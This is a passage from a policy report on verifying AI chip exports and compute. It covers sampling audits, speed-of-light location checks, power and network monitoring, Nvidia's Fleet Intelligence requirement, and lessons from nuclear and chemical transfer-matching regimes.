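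Such sampling needs few chips. If an owner has secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is gone. If the owner has sold only 1%, BIS would need to request about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes are nearly the same for an owner of 10,000 chips as for an owner of 100,000, so the method suits large fleets. It works less well for a small reseller, which may no longer own anything by the time BIS has the list.

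Delay-based checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. But a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is in China, because networks delay signals for many ordinary reasons. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites Grunewald's point that the method can rule out a chip being farther away than it should be.

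The checks are cheap by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. But the checks don't work while a chip is in a box, so they would miss a diversion during shipping until the chip failed to appear.

### Power meters and network records

Electricity use gives a rough check on an owner's declared chip count. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. A site with 100,000 busy H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts. If the owner had declared only 60,000, which need about 84 megawatts, the extra consumption would need explaining. Low consumption is less informative, because the chips could be idle or somewhere else.

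Power data is much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical mechanisms, points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. Software that also used data on network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

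Small projects are also hard to detect. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, about a thousandth of the demand of the 100,000-chip site.

Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature.

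Inspectors could use network records to check a developer's account of its work after the fact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that takes a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner keeps the data, and the inspector gets only the fingerprints. Later, the inspector can pick some fingerprints at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which tests whether the declared work produced it. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

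Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The device would have to be the site's only connection to the outside world, and someone would have to verify this physically. It can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

Hidden sites are a separate problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared work is what the owner claims, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Most of the checks in the table help with declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald attribute nuclear inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly to a focus on particular facilities. Inspectors later began to consider everything they knew about a country, including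 information from outside its declared sites.

When a company supplies its own compute, the closest equivalent to a trading partner may be an employee. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, while most of the technical measures still need development and testing.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Location checks are moving from proposals to conditions of sale. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud providers focused on AI) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA also said it would keep visiting customer sites after delivery.

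Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if every chip were a newer model worth 2.5 H100s, that would be more than five million chips, and the software would cover less than 2% of them. Coverage should grow, but the requirement doesn't extend to American cloud companies or to developers that run their own data centres without renting them out, so it reaches very little of the compute that large companies supply to themselves.

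Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no start date and no penalty for refusing. It also reports Nvidia's statement that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed proof of identity that the software relies on. If so, the H100s already in data centres abroad would need some other check.

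Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, while CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting a bill to require such checks, puts the figure at about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably separate Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, so officials might not know which country should send an inspector.

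A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. That criticism is right about remote rental, but proof that a chip is in Singapore still shows that it isn't in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

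The more serious problem is that Nvidia is checking its own customers. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia announced the requirement while facing US government scrutiny over Chinese access to its chips, in the same week that its chief executive was due to testify before Congress. Finding few missing chips would help Nvidia argue for continued exports, while finding many could drive away customers and bring tighter controls. But a weak tool would also hurt Nvidia badly if someone else found chips that its software had missed. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location technology measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Giving BIS or an outside auditor the original measurements would make the results easier to trust.

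Customers may want the tool if it helps them buy chips. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server builder with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped get sales approved.

### Nuclear material

Two international systems already compare reports from both sides of a transfer. The older one is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The sender reports each shipment, the receiver reports its arrival, and the IAEA compares the reports in a process called transit matching.

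A good receiver's report relies on the receiver's own measurements, as American rules for nuclear material require. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company that receives nuclear material must test what arrived, including its weight and enrichment, and record the results on its own part of the form. It can't just copy the sender's figures, as Norwegian workers could copy their employers' wage reports.

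*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, a report from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, puts the number of nuclear transactions reported to the IAEA at about 900,000 a year, including about 500,000 transfers within or between countries. The agency's software could automatically match about 95% of the domestic transfers, but only 25% of the foreign ones. If a fifth of the transfers were foreign, for example, staff would have to deal with 75,000 foreign and 20,000 domestic transfers that the software couldn't match.

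Most of those failures need not mean that material is missing, because a sender and a receiver may give the same batch different names. The IAEA encourages receivers to include the sender's batch name, with mixed success, and *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* notes that container numbers were not required either. This is a strong argument for using the serial numbers that chips already have.

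When the software can't match the reports, staff try to match them by hand. The agency uses the results to evaluate each country and includes relevant issues in its annual safeguards report. In a serious case, its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council. Unmatched reports are therefore considered as part of a wider investigation, and a bookkeeping error doesn't automatically lead to an accusation.

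### Imports and exports of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows trade in many chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Each year, countries declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW counts a discrepancy when one country declares a transfer above a set threshold and the other declares nothing, or when their figures differ by more than that threshold.

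For 2019, countries declared 1,603 transfers of chemicals on the treaty's second and third lists, according to the OPCW figures in the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*. Of these, 817 were above the thresholds, and 581 of those, or 71%, had discrepancies, which involved 92 countries. It is very unlikely that so many governments were hiding chemical weapons, so most of the discrepancies probably came from poor or inconsistent records. The system is therefore weak at detecting a real diversion, which would be one of hundreds of mismatches.

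Customs classifications are part of the difficulty, as they are with AI servers. The World Customs Organization introduced separate codes for some of the treaty's chemicals in 2017, which should have made them easier to track, but most large transfers still didn't match two years later. OPCW (2022) and OPCW (2024) still include sections on transfer discrepancies.

The OPCW can ask the two governments to explain a discrepancy, but it can't fine them or withhold a refund, as Chile's tax authority could with firms. A government also gains little from correcting the record, because the company that shipped the chemical has already been paid and the customer has the chemical.

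The IAEA's nuclear percentage counts reports that software could pair, while the OPCW's chemical percentage counts differences that exceeded a threshold. Both still suggest that an international compute register would start with many mismatches between honest reports, even with serial numbers.

### Why the chain breaks at a border

Suppose an American exporter ships 1,000 chips to a dealer in country B. The dealer sells 900 to a local data centre and 100 to a buyer in country C. American officials see 1,000 chips leave, B's officials see 1,000 arrive and 100 leave, and C's officials see 100 arrive. If all three share their records, they can trace every chip to its new country.

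If B doesn't share its records, American officials can't tell whether some of the 1,000 chips went on to C or all of them stayed in B. C's import records name a dealer that may mean nothing to anyone outside B. American officials can see only the seller's report of the export, just as tax officials see only the shop's report of a sale to a household. Malaysia's request for the names of American chip importers shows that the country receiving the chips can also lack the other side's records.

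The VAT system has a similar weakness, which missing traders exploit, but EU countries do exchange their sales statements. No equivalent body receives records from both chip exporters and chip importers. An international version would need countries to report chips' serial numbers at departure and arrival, within a fixed time, to an organisation that could compare them. It would also need to record resales, or a dealer could correctly report receiving a chip and then sell it without leaving a record.

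Governments would have to trust that organisation with commercially and militarily sensitive information. It could tell each country only about unmatched chips, without revealing the rest of another country's stock. Someone would also have to investigate those chips on site. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* describes how even matching American nuclear shipments with foreign receipts requires close coordination between US agencies, the facilities that handle the material, the IAEA and foreign partners.

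Access to chips could persuade many countries to join, since they depend on foreign suppliers. It would have less influence over China, which makes some of its own AI chips and has reason not to disclose the ones smuggled in. If China stayed out, other governments could estimate its stock from memory shipments, power use and intelligence, but they would have no reports from Chinese factories and owners to check those estimates against.

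The United States might be reluctant for a different reason. Its companies own most of the world's AI compute, so they would have the most to disclose. Under the nuclear system, most countries must report their transfers, but countries with nuclear weapons do so voluntarily, according to *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014). A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would make reporting voluntary for the largest data centres.
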